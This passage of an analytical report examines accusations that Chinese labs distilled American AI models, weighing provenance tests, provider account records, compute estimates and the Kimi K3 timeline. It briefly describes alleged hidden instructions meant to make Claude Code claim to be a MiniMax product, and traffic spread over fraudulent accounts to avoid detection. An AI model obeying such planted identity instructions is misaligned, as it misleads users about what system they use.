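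Huawei faced this accusation in July 2025, days after it released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE. An anonymous account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the model had an "extraordinary correlation" with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) reports. According to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, the paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the distributions of the two models' attention parameters. HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

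Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that it had developed the model independently, without "incremental training of other manufacturers' models", and trained it on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, in line with the relevant rules. The accusation later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that the Wayback Machine still has a copy. A former employee also claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen, according to a summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

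The copyright line fits Huawei's explanation, because a developer can reuse published code without using the weights that came with it. The correlation is potentially more serious, but it compares distributions of weights, not individual weights. Pangu has 72 billion parameters, about five times as many as the Qwen model, so most of its weights can't have a direct counterpart. Similar designs and training methods could also produce similar distributions, so whether 0.927 is suspicious depends on how high the figure is for models known to be unrelated. Anyone can make that comparison because the weights are public. Even if the accusation were correct, it would show continued training, not distillation.

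A developer who suspects copying can also test a model without its weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact statistical tests of whether a model was trained independently of the developer's own. The tests look for traces of the order of the training texts used for the developer's model, which an independent model should not have. The developer must supply at least part of that order, and the tests need either a great deal of text from the suspected model or several newly trained models.

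### Shared web data and shared teachers

Tests based on text share a weakness. Two models can resemble each other because both learned from the same third source, such as the web. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek says it pre-trained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If this is accurate, V3 could have picked up some of OpenAI's style from those pages alone.

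A shared teacher causes the same problem. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and identified DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview as its most likely teachers. One possible explanation is that all three models learned from o1, whose hidden reasoning the test couldn't use. The researchers also had no suitable earlier checkpoint and used GPT-2 XL instead, so they consider the result highly uncertain. SCOUT's accuracy in naming the exact teacher also drops sharply when the list of candidates includes the teacher's close relatives.

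Several tests from 2026 try to subtract the shared part. SCOUT uses the distances between candidates. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, uses reference models. The suspect and the reference models answer the same questions, and the auditor checks whether the candidate teacher scores the suspect's answers higher than the reference models' answers. Wadhwa and colleagues had found that comparing teachers' scores without reference models was unreliable. The correction works only if the reference models have had about as much exposure to the shared source as the suspect. If they are older and saw fewer AI-written web pages, the suspect will look distilled from the candidate even if it wasn't.

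Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short preliminary study, control for this more directly by training the comparison models themselves:

1. The teacher's owner finds the questions that the suspect's developer sent to the teacher. The study used 500.
2. The auditor trains 50 "shadow" models on the teacher's worked reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. All of them start from the same base model.
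3. For each question, the auditor measures how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning, then calculates how much better the suspect's score fits the first group than the second.
4. The auditor adds up this evidence over all questions to get a total, $\Lambda$, and ranks the suspect among the $M$ independent shadow models:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{independent shadows with a total of at least } \Lambda\}}{M + 1}$$

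Anything both groups share, such as the base model's web data and the questions, should cancel out. A single answer was weak evidence, since a distilled model outscored an independent one only about two-thirds of the time. The totals over 500 answers separated the two groups perfectly, and the test still detected students trained on paraphrased reasoning. But with 50 independent shadow models, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so an auditor who wanted stronger evidence would have to train many more.

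The test also assumes that the owner can identify the right questions in its logs and that the auditor can imitate the suspect's training. It doesn't yet account for other possible teachers, because the independent shadow models learned from reference answers and not from another model's reasoning. A lab that had trained on GPT's reasoning might therefore be wrongly flagged as having trained on Claude's. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need a third group of shadow models trained on GPT's answers to the same questions.

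## What do companies' account records show about distillation?

A company that serves a model from its own computers keeps account records, which are private logs of who sent which requests. Tests of style or weights start from the suspected student, while account records start from the teacher. In 2026 they became the main basis for public accusations of distillation against Chinese labs, first from OpenAI and Anthropic and then from the US government. An accusation of this kind makes four claims:

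1. Someone sent a large number of requests in order to collect training material.
2. The accused lab was behind them.
3. The lab trained a model on the answers.
4. That training explains how capable the model is.

A provider's logs record the requests and often contain clues about who sent them. They don't show what the recipient did with the answers once those left the provider's servers.

### OpenAI's memo to Congress

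On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House of Representatives' select committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. According to Reuters, which saw the memo, OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, adds that OpenAI said the activity had continued over the past year. Press reports on the memo don't give the number of accounts or requests or explain how OpenAI connected the accounts to DeepSeek's staff.

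The Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI also wrote about censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot and the loss of safeguards in copied models. Those concerns make it important to know whether the accusation is true, but they aren't evidence for it. The committee had already called distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely" in 2025, according to Mahmood's written testimony for one of its hearings. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on the memo and DeepSeek didn't immediately respond.

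### Anthropic's February figures

Anthropic gave numbers eleven days later. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese labs of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It expressed "high confidence" in each attribution:

| Lab | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the lab |
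|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Metadata and infrastructure, plus timing that fit its public product roadmap |

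Anthropic's best attribution is for the company with the fewest exchanges. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, but those accounts sent less than 1% of the total. Anthropic attributes nearly four-fifths of the exchanges to MiniMax, without mentioning any individuals. It also says other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms "in some cases", but doesn't specify which companies or which cases.

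The figure of 24,000 accounts is hard to interpret. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts and that a single reseller's network once ran more than 20,000. According to Anthropic, that network mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. If the network is part of the total, most of the 24,000 accounts belonged to a reseller, and some may have served people with no connection to any lab.

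Anthropic writes that it is publishing to "make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". It released a set of totals, a description of its methods and one prompt that approximates those it saw, but no logs, no sample of real requests, no start dates and no token counts. It has good reasons to hold the logs back, since they contain customers' conversations and could help distillers avoid detection, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

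### The Alibaba letters and totals

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic attributed the campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. This is looser than "specific researchers", because an affiliated operator could be an employee, a contractor or a supplier. Alibaba didn't immediately respond.

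Anthropic reported distillation by more labs in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of misuse of Claude and, according to WDEZ, describes distillation by seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi. Alibaba was again the largest case. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

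The June and September totals can't be added because they overlap in time, but they are consistent. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September total includes all 28.8 million of the June exchanges, it leaves at least 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak. On these figures, daily traffic more than tripled after the period covered by the letter. Either the campaign grew just as Anthropic was reporting it to the Senate, or Anthropic later found earlier traffic that it had missed.

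The second explanation is quite possible. Toner (2026), in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, says the leading American companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse of all kinds, partly because stricter checks make their products harder to use. A provider counts only what it detected and classified as distillation, so the true number could be higher, or lower if the provider misclassified ordinary customers.

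### The White House memo and the agencies' advisory

The US government first formally addressed the accusations on 23 April, in a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes its central finding that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns. Kratsios promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. He gave no account-level evidence and did not name DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that a later State Department cable named all three.

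The joint advisory in which three US agencies disputed DeepSeek's cost figure is much more specific. Published on 8 September as AA26-251A, it names six companies and the models that each had targeted:

- DeepSeek used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from late 2024.
- Moonshot used 18 American models from mid-2025, including Claude Fable 5 for its model Kimi K3.
- Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen at customer service and multi-step tasks.
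- MiniMax used Claude and Gemini models for its M2 model.
- StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models for its Step 4 model, in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

The agencies said the companies generally disguised their traffic by spreading it over many accounts, cloud platforms and resellers. They also listed warning signs for providers, such as groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes their conclusion that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The public evidence includes neither the records needed to check the list nor an explanation of how the agencies matched each company to its requests.

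The advisory is only partly independent of Anthropic's February post. Some of its most striking details had already appeared there, including that MiniMax turned to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release and that DeepSeek asked models to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies also cite industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. The material on StepFun and Z.AI can't come from the February post, which doesn't mention either company. The agencies may have received it from the American companies or gathered it themselves.

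The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice, goes further than the agencies did.

### Were the labs behind the requests?

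The providers' records are very strong evidence that the requests were made. OpenAI and Anthropic each run the servers that received them, and many employees would have to cooperate to invent tens of millions of exchanges. Anthropic has also given its information to other labs, cloud companies and the authorities, some of whom could notice if it didn't match their own.

Connecting the requests to a lab takes more interpretation. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so people there who want it often go through resellers, whose customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare. A burst of disguised traffic from China is therefore weak evidence against any particular company. The metadata matters much more, though Anthropic doesn't say what it contained. A coding request can easily include a user name in a file path or the address of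 a company's internal server. If several such details pointed to the same lab, they would be hard to explain unless the requests came from that lab.

A lab can also obtain a rival's answers without sending any requests itself. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, describes middlemen who resell access and also distil models. The article is based on a report by the newsletter ChinaTalk, and warns that the report relies largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence. If a reseller kept its customers' conversations and sold them to a lab, the provider's records would identify the reseller but not the lab. Account records can therefore support an accusation, but a lab's absence from them doesn't rule out distillation.

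### Did the labs train on the answers?

An AI lab may send requests to a competitor's model for reasons other than distillation. Its engineers may use the model to write code, or its researchers may compare it with their own. A coding agent sends a new request at every step, so 500 requests a day isn't many. If 200 engineers each used an agent at that rate, they would reach Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in 34 working days and MiniMax's 13 million in 130. Using Claude this way from China would break Anthropic's rules without being distillation.

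The content of the requests is better evidence of distillation than their number. Anthropic reports that hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill, which a programmer has no need to do. The DeepSeek requests are the most suggestive, although there were few of them. Some asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a completed answer, which has little practical use except to produce worked examples for training. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, which is more ambiguous because researchers do this to evaluate models as well as to train them.

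Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. This timing fits the collection of training data, but it would also fit a lab testing its unreleased model against the best competitor, since that lab would want to switch to a new competitor immediately. The volume and the repetitive prompts make training the more likely explanation, but Anthropic can't see MiniMax's training system.

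The agencies also name the models that they say the answers helped to train, but release dates limit some of these claims. As with the original V3, only the older GPT models on DeepSeek's list came out early enough to have helped train the first R1. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, so a campaign that the agencies date from "at least mid-2025" had little time to contribute to it. Later updates to K2 fit the campaign's dates better.

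MiniMax also allegedly used hidden instructions to try to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. The purpose isn't clear. MiniMax may have wanted answers that already carried its own name, so that the data would contain no "I'm Claude" for a student model to learn.

A provider could strengthen its case by combining its logs with one of the tests for open-weight models. Chen and Du's method, for example, requires the questions that the suspect sent to the teacher, which only the provider has. Moonshot and MiniMax publish weights, so Anthropic could run such a test on their models, but it doesn't report one in its February post.

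A lawsuit could also bring out evidence from both sides, because American courts can order companies to hand over internal documents. So far the American companies have preferred to lobby, and no court has examined the logs. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that the companies chose lobbying because neither country's law offers a clear basis for a civil claim (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026).

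### How much could the answers matter?

The volumes are tiny compared with pre-training. Anthropic doesn't publish the length of the answers, so the following table uses an assumed length of 1,000 tokens per answer. It compares the totals with 15 trillion tokens, about the size of each model's pre-training set for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Tokens in the answers | Share of 15 trillion |
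|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 0.001% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 0.02% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 0.09% |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 29 billion | 0.2% |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 1% |

Answers with long reasoning could easily run to 10,000 tokens, which would multiply every share by ten. Claude's answers to Alibaba would then be a substantial body of text. Its answers to each of the other three labs would still be less than 1% of a pre-training set, so none of those three could have replaced its pre-training with them.

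Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. The model has already learned most of its knowledge and grammar, and a modest number of examples can teach it how to use them, such as when to check a result, how to divide up a task, and what to do after a tool returns an error. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to its small distilled models. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would equal almost a fifth of that set. The 3.4 million it attributes to Moonshot would be more than three times the 940,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 data.

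These comparisons somewhat overstate how much training data the larger campaigns yielded, because one training example can take many exchanges. A coding agent may need 50 exchanges to finish one task. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 completed tasks. A lab would also discard failed attempts and near-duplicates. Even so, a quarter of a million worked tasks would be a useful dataset, particularly if it covered something the lab's own model did badly.

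A rival's model can also help with reinforcement learning by grading the student's answers, without writing any of the text that the student is trained on. A few tokens in a grade can influence an update based on thousands of tokens. But grading takes many requests. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during its training, so 150,000 grades would have covered less than 3% of them. A lab with that few grades would do better to train a small grading model on them and use it to grade the rest.

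Anthropic mentions another use, in which the rival's model invents tasks and the student learns by attempting them. Tens of thousands of tasks may be enough. Because the student writes all its own answers, it would probably pick up little of the rival model's style, and most text-based tests wouldn't detect the distillation.

So the answers plausibly helped, but the account records can't show how much. Measuring that would take two versions of a model, one trained with the rival's answers and one without, and only the accused lab could produce them. Anthropic nevertheless states that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models, and the agencies call distillation the core of the labs' strategy. The best public evidence for a large effect is DeepSeek's comparison, in which a 32-billion-parameter model gained far more from training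 on R1's reasoning than from reinforcement learning alone. But that model was small and R1 was much stronger, whereas a lab whose model is already close to Claude in ability has less to gain.

Anthropic also has an interest in the stronger claim, about why the Chinese labs' models are good. In its February post, it argues for export controls on chips and says that people wrongly take the labs' progress as proof that the controls don't work. That doesn't make its logs of the labs' requests less reliable, but it is a reason to ask for separate evidence for the stronger claim.

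### What the accused have said

DeepSeek has given the most direct reply, though it did so before any of the 2026 accusations. *Nature* published the referees' exchanges with DeepSeek alongside the R1 paper in September 2025. In them, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged, both there and in its statement about V3, that the base model's training data included web pages containing AI-written text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples. But other groups had since tried similar methods, and their results suggested to him that reinforcement learning could reach R1's level without those examples.

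That denial concerns OpenAI's reasoning and the first version of R1. It doesn't cover requests to Claude or anything DeepSeek trained later, so the denial and Anthropic's accusation could both be true.

Most of the other companies have not responded publicly to the accusations. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported no public response from any of the three labs in February, and none of the six companies named in the September advisory replied to The Next Web for its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A company facing possible sanctions has reasons to stay silent whether or not the accusation is true.

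Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique. A critique from Fudan University in Shanghai also describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry.

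The accusers agree that distillation is common. Anthropic calls it legitimate in the same post, and the agencies say much the same. Their complaint is about false accounts, broken terms of service and scale, so defending the technique in general doesn't answer it. If anything, saying that everyone distils makes it more believable that these labs did too.

Other critics call Anthropic's accusation hypocritical. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its own training data, and asks where theft ends and standard practice begins. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports the same charge, along with the suspicion that Anthropic wants tighter rules for its Chinese competitors. These are fair arguments about what governments should do, but they have no bearing on whether the requests were sent or the answers used.

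### Labs that name a rival's model

Some developers disclose which other companies' models they used to train their own. In its report on its model Inkling, the American lab Thinking Machines names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as a source of training data. Account records leave open whether a model's outputs were used in training, and a statement like this settles that question. Outsiders can't verify the statement, but a lab has little reason to falsely claim that it used a competitor's model.

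When another lab distills Moonshot's K2.5, Moonshot's account records might contain no trace of it. K2.5's weights are public, so the lab can download them and generate as much text as it likes on its own chips. Only the owner of a closed model can count on seeing the requests, and only if they come to its own service. This is part of why the public accusations concern Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, while distillation from open models goes largely uncounted.

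Inkling also shows how a teacher model's influence can spread to labs that never queried it. If Kimi K2.5 did learn from Claude, some of Claude's habits could have reached Inkling through Kimi's answers. A style test might then connect Inkling to Claude even if Thinking Machines never sent Anthropic a request.

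## Was Kimi K3 distilled from Claude?

In July 2026, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Within a week, a White House official accused the company of distilling it from Claude Fable 5. It is hard to establish which model, if any, K3 was distilled from. Its training compute is also hard to establish, because Moonshot has disclosed less about it than DeepSeek did about V3's.

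### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 for all users |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 in its apps and API |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights and a 47-page technical report |
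| 8 September | Three US agencies name K3 in their advisory on distillation |
| 30 September | OpenAI accuses Moonshot of large-scale distillation |

iGeeksBlog's *Claude Fable 5 is returning after US export controls are lifted* dates the model's launch to 9 June; 1 July is when access returned. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all users because it couldn't check their nationality in real time.

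Accounts also differ by a day on when Kratsios made his accusation. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 22 July.

China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In the same statement, the ministry argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, which makes its denial harder to believe. Moonshot's own reply was about timing.

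### How much compute did K3 take?

At launch, Moonshot said that K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* noted that Moonshot did not give the number of active parameters. Multiplying 2.8 trillion by 16/896 gives an estimate of 50 billion. Moonshot gave the number eleven days later, and the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), puts it at 104 billion, more than twice that estimate.

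The guess is wrong because every token also passes through attention layers and two large shared experts. A newsletter's summary of *Kimi K3* gives more exact counts of 2.78 trillion total parameters and 104.2 billion used per token. If both are right, about 56 billion parameters must be in the parts that every token uses.

Outsiders can check these counts because the weights are public, and some have already used the files to study the design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 93 layers in the released configuration, of which only 24 use full attention. The other 69 use a kind of attention whose compute per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, so $6ND$ should leave out less of K3's attention compute than it would for a model with full attention in every layer.

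The other input, the number of training tokens, is the problem. It doesn't appear in the abstract or in the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), and neither do GPU-hours. The newsletter summary doesn't mention them. Nor does genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, which is detailed enough to include how many milliseconds a training sandbox takes to save its state. Without a token count, the formula gives only a range:

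| Assumed training tokens | Reason for the assumption | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as Kimi K2 | $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 16 trillion | Reaches $10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 36 trillion | Same as Qwen3-8B | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 50 trillion | Same tokens per active parameter as K2 | $3.1 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 160 trillion | Reaches $10^{26}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |

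Kimi K3's total training compute seems most likely to be $1$–$3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly three to ten times K2's. Pre-training above $10^{26}$ FLOP would have needed more than four times as many tokens as Qwen3-8B, which already had an unusually large training set for its size.

Reinforcement learning could add a lot. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, the isolated environments in which a model attempts tasks, during K3's training and evaluation. Suppose each one held a single attempt of 50,000 tokens. At $8N$ per token:

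$$8 \times (104.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (51.2 \times 10^{6}) \times 50{,}000 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is about a fifth of a $10^{25}$ pre-training run. If the attempts averaged 200,000 tokens, which is possible for a model built for long tasks, reinforcement learning would have used almost as much compute as pre-training.

Moonshot has published too little for outsiders to run a consistency check. If it had reported training on 16 trillion tokens, outsiders would expect about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. A claim of 2 million would be impossible even if the chips ran at their 16-bit peak throughout. A GPU-hour figure would also have given some idea of the size of Moonshot's cluster, a sensitive subject while the United States restricts chip exports to China.

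Without knowing K3's total training compute, nobody can say that the model is suspiciously good for its compute and use that as evidence of distillation. Claims that K3 was cheap to build are equally poorly supported. The blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper* (ignacyr, 2026) treats distillation as the reason that K3 cost so much less than leading American models, but a footnote says that the lower cost is inferred from usage prices, which are weak evidence of what training cost.

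### What a 2.5-fold efficiency gain means

Moonshot attributes "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over K2 to K3's new design and to better training and data recipes. If $C_{\text{K2}}(L)$ and $C_{\text{K3}}(L)$ are the compute that each recipe needs to reach a loss $L$, the natural reading is:

$$\frac{C_{\text{K2}}(L)}{C_{\text{K3}}(L)} \approx 2.5$$

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes this as 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, which makes the gain sound larger than it is, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. With an exponent of 0.07, as in recent experiments on small models, 2.5 times the effective compute lowers loss by at most 6%.

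Even with the efficiency gain, K3 would have used 3.3 times as much compute as K2 if it was trained on 16 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by the efficiency gain suggests that matching K3 with K2's recipe would have taken about eight times K2's actual compute. On those assumptions, more of the improvement came from a bigger run than from a better recipe.

The released material allows only a partial test. Moonshot published the weights and much of its software, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that it withheld the training datasets. Other researchers could train small models with the K2 and K3 designs on the same public text and compare the curves. That would measure the design's contribution but not the data's, which may be larger. In Patel and Han's experiments with public recipes, better data saved about three times as much compute as better training methods did.

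Greater sparsity probably explains little of the gain. K2 already used one in 48 of its experts for each token, and K3 uses one in 56. Moonshot had found that a much larger change, from one in eight to one in 48, reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 1.69.

*Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report, describes a small change to the less compute-intensive attention layers that lets the whole calculation run on a chip's fast matrix units. This should cut GPU-hours but leave the FLOP count about the same, so anyone trying to reproduce the 2.5 would need to know whether Moonshot measured GPU-hours or FLOPs.

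### Did Moonshot have time to distil Fable 5?

According to ignacyr, Moonshot replied to Kratsios that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a leading model. The AI researcher Braden Hancock and others have made similar arguments.

Fable 5 was available for three days in June and 15 days in July before K3 came out, so anyone relying on the public service had only 18 days to use it.

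This is a strong argument against Fable as the main source of K3's ability. The Alibaba campaign, the busiest that Anthropic has described, peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, 18 days would yield 54 million answers. Even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, that is 540 billion tokens, or about 3% of a 16-trillion-token pre-training set. Pre-training K3 on 16 trillion tokens within those 18 days would also have required about 16,000 H100s and left no time for anything else. Moonshot must have done most of the pre-training before Fable was available. Moonshot also wrote in its launch post that an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimizing chip software late in the project.

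Fine-tuning is much quicker. Matching the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its small distilled models would take about 44,000 answers a day from Fable over 18 days. If each ran to 10,000 tokens, training K3 on them once would take:

$$6 \times (104.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \approx 5.0 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s could do this in three and a half hours. Even at a tenth of that speed, it would take less than two days.

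The order of K3's post-training makes it harder to add fine-tuning examples late in development than the arithmetic suggests. Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine in-house teachers, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and finally distilled all nine into K3. Adding new examples to the first step would have meant repeating the later steps. Moonshot could more easily have used Fable near the end, either for a final round of fine-tuning or to write tasks and grade answers. The dates allow this, but nothing public shows that it happened.

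Moonshot could also have had access to Fable before 9 June, since AI companies often let selected customers try a model early. This is speculation, but the timeline argument simply assumes it didn't happen.

The argument doesn't apply to older Claude models. The 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot in February took place months before Fable 5 existed, and the US agencies date Moonshot's use of American models from mid-2025. Moonshot could have trained K3 on answers from older Claude models at any stage. Its reply about the 37 days answers Kratsios's accusation, but not the broader question of whether Moonshot distilled K3 from Claude.

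### Signs of Claude in K3's answers

The most widely repeated sign of distillation is that K3 calls itself Claude. Ignacyr reports that this happens 15% of the time, but doesn't give the prompts, the language, the number of attempts or whether there was a system prompt. If the figure came from 20 attempts, its 95% confidence interval would run from 3% to 38%.

A more careful measurement wouldn't help much in testing the accusation about Fable. Kimi K2.5 was already calling itself Claude in January, so K3 could do the same without having been trained on any text from Fable. K3 may even have learned it from Moonshot's own models. If K2.5 wrote candidate answers for K3, as K1.5 did for K2, some of those answers could have identified the model as Claude.

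In *Open models recap*, a podcast on K3 with Lambert, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that models learn to say "I am Claude" during fine-tuning, when their manner is formed, and gain their strongest abilities later, in reinforcement learning. Some models, though, give a rival's name after pre-training alone. Still, Brand's distinction means that a model could take its manner from Claude and get most of its skill elsewhere.

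Ignacyr also mentions that people who compared K3's answers with other models' found them similar to Claude's. Ko and colleagues' style test matched 85% of texts from K2.6, K3's predecessor, to Claude, so similar answers from K3 would be unsurprising. They could come from the same web pages, the same older Claude answers or K2.6 itself.

Reports that K3 repeats text specific to Claude may be better evidence, depending on the text. Anthropic publishes some of the documents that shape Claude's behaviour, including its constitution, so a model can learn passages from them by training on web text. If K3 repeated a long passage that Claude produces reliably and that isn't on any public page, that would be much harder to explain without distillation. If Fable produced the passage but older Claude models didn't, that would also point to Fable as the teacher. Anyone reporting a match should say where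 else the passage appears.

### The officials' claims

Kratsios wrote on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". CyberScoop reports that he didn't explain how the government knew. The next day, Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had criticised the lack of evidence, and that some had pointed to K3's technical innovations. The criticism about evidence is fair, but the innovations don't rule out distillation, because a lab can design an original attention layer and still train the model on answers from another lab's model.

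The government may well have seen account records from Anthropic. If so, it matters which requests they contain, because Moonshot had an ordinary reason to use Fable, which was to compare it with K3. Moonshot's launch post compares K3 with Fable 5 on dozens of benchmarks, including Moonshot's internal Kimi Code Bench, on which Fable scored 76.9 and K3 72.9. To get Fable's score, Moonshot or someone working for it must have given Fable the company's private coding questions before 16 July. Logs of those requests could look a lot like distillation, with many difficult coding tasks coming from accounts connected to Moonshot. The logs would be evidence of distillation only if the number or content of the requests went well beyond what testing needs.

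Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim about watermarks is a different kind of claim, because a sound watermark test can be very strong evidence. To be convincing, a result would need a p-value and the results of the same test on models that had never learned from Claude. It would also matter whether the watermark was only in Fable's answers or also in those of older Claude models. Before 27 July, only the weaker, text-only version of the test was possible. Bessent may also have used "watermark" more loosely, for something like Claude's name or favourite phrases, which would be much weaker evidence. Outsiders can't tell which he meant.

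*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30 September of using wide-scale distillation to improve its models, but describes no supporting evidence. OpenAI has its own account records, so its accusation isn't just a repetition of Anthropic's. If OpenAI is right, it is more likely that Moonshot routinely collects rivals' answers, but that wouldn't be direct evidence that it distilled Claude. Distillation from GPT would also complicate tests of K3's style, because a model trained on both GPT's and Claude's answers could resemble either one.

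### Lambert's assessment

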